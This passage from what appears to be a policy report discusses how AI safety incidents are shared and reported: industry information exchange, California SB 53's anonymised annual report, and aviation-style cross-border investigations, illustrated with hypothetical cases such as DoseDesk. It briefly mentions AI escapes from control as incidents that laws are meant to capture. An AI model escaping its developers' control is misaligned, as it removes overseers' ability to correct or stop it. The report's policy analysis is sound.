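AI developers already share some information privately. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The Forum's slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish this continuous exchange from formal reports to a government. Engineers may speak more freely in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange prevents any incidents. A small supplier such as DoseDesk's may also never hear the lessons.

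Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The first report may contain very little. Fischer and Presta write that no escape so far has clearly met the definition in California's law or the similar ones in New York and Illinois.

Anonymity is also difficult when there are so few developers. If a table shows one incident in which an agent with payment permissions failed at a bank, readers might be able to identify the company. The authority could merge small categories or combine several years, but either would remove detail that engineers want. Totals are useful for showing that a safeguard often fails. To explain how it failed, the authority would do better to publish a short account of the fault and the repair, leaving out the company's name where possible.

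When an airliner crashes, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. AI authorities could do the same. Country A would lead the investigation into DoseDesk, and the country where Larch's developer is based would join it and help obtain the model's records. Country B would at least receive a warning with the names and versions of the product and the model, a description of the error, and the fix. A pharmacist there could act on the warning the same day, and none of this would require sending customers' conversations or the developer's code abroad.
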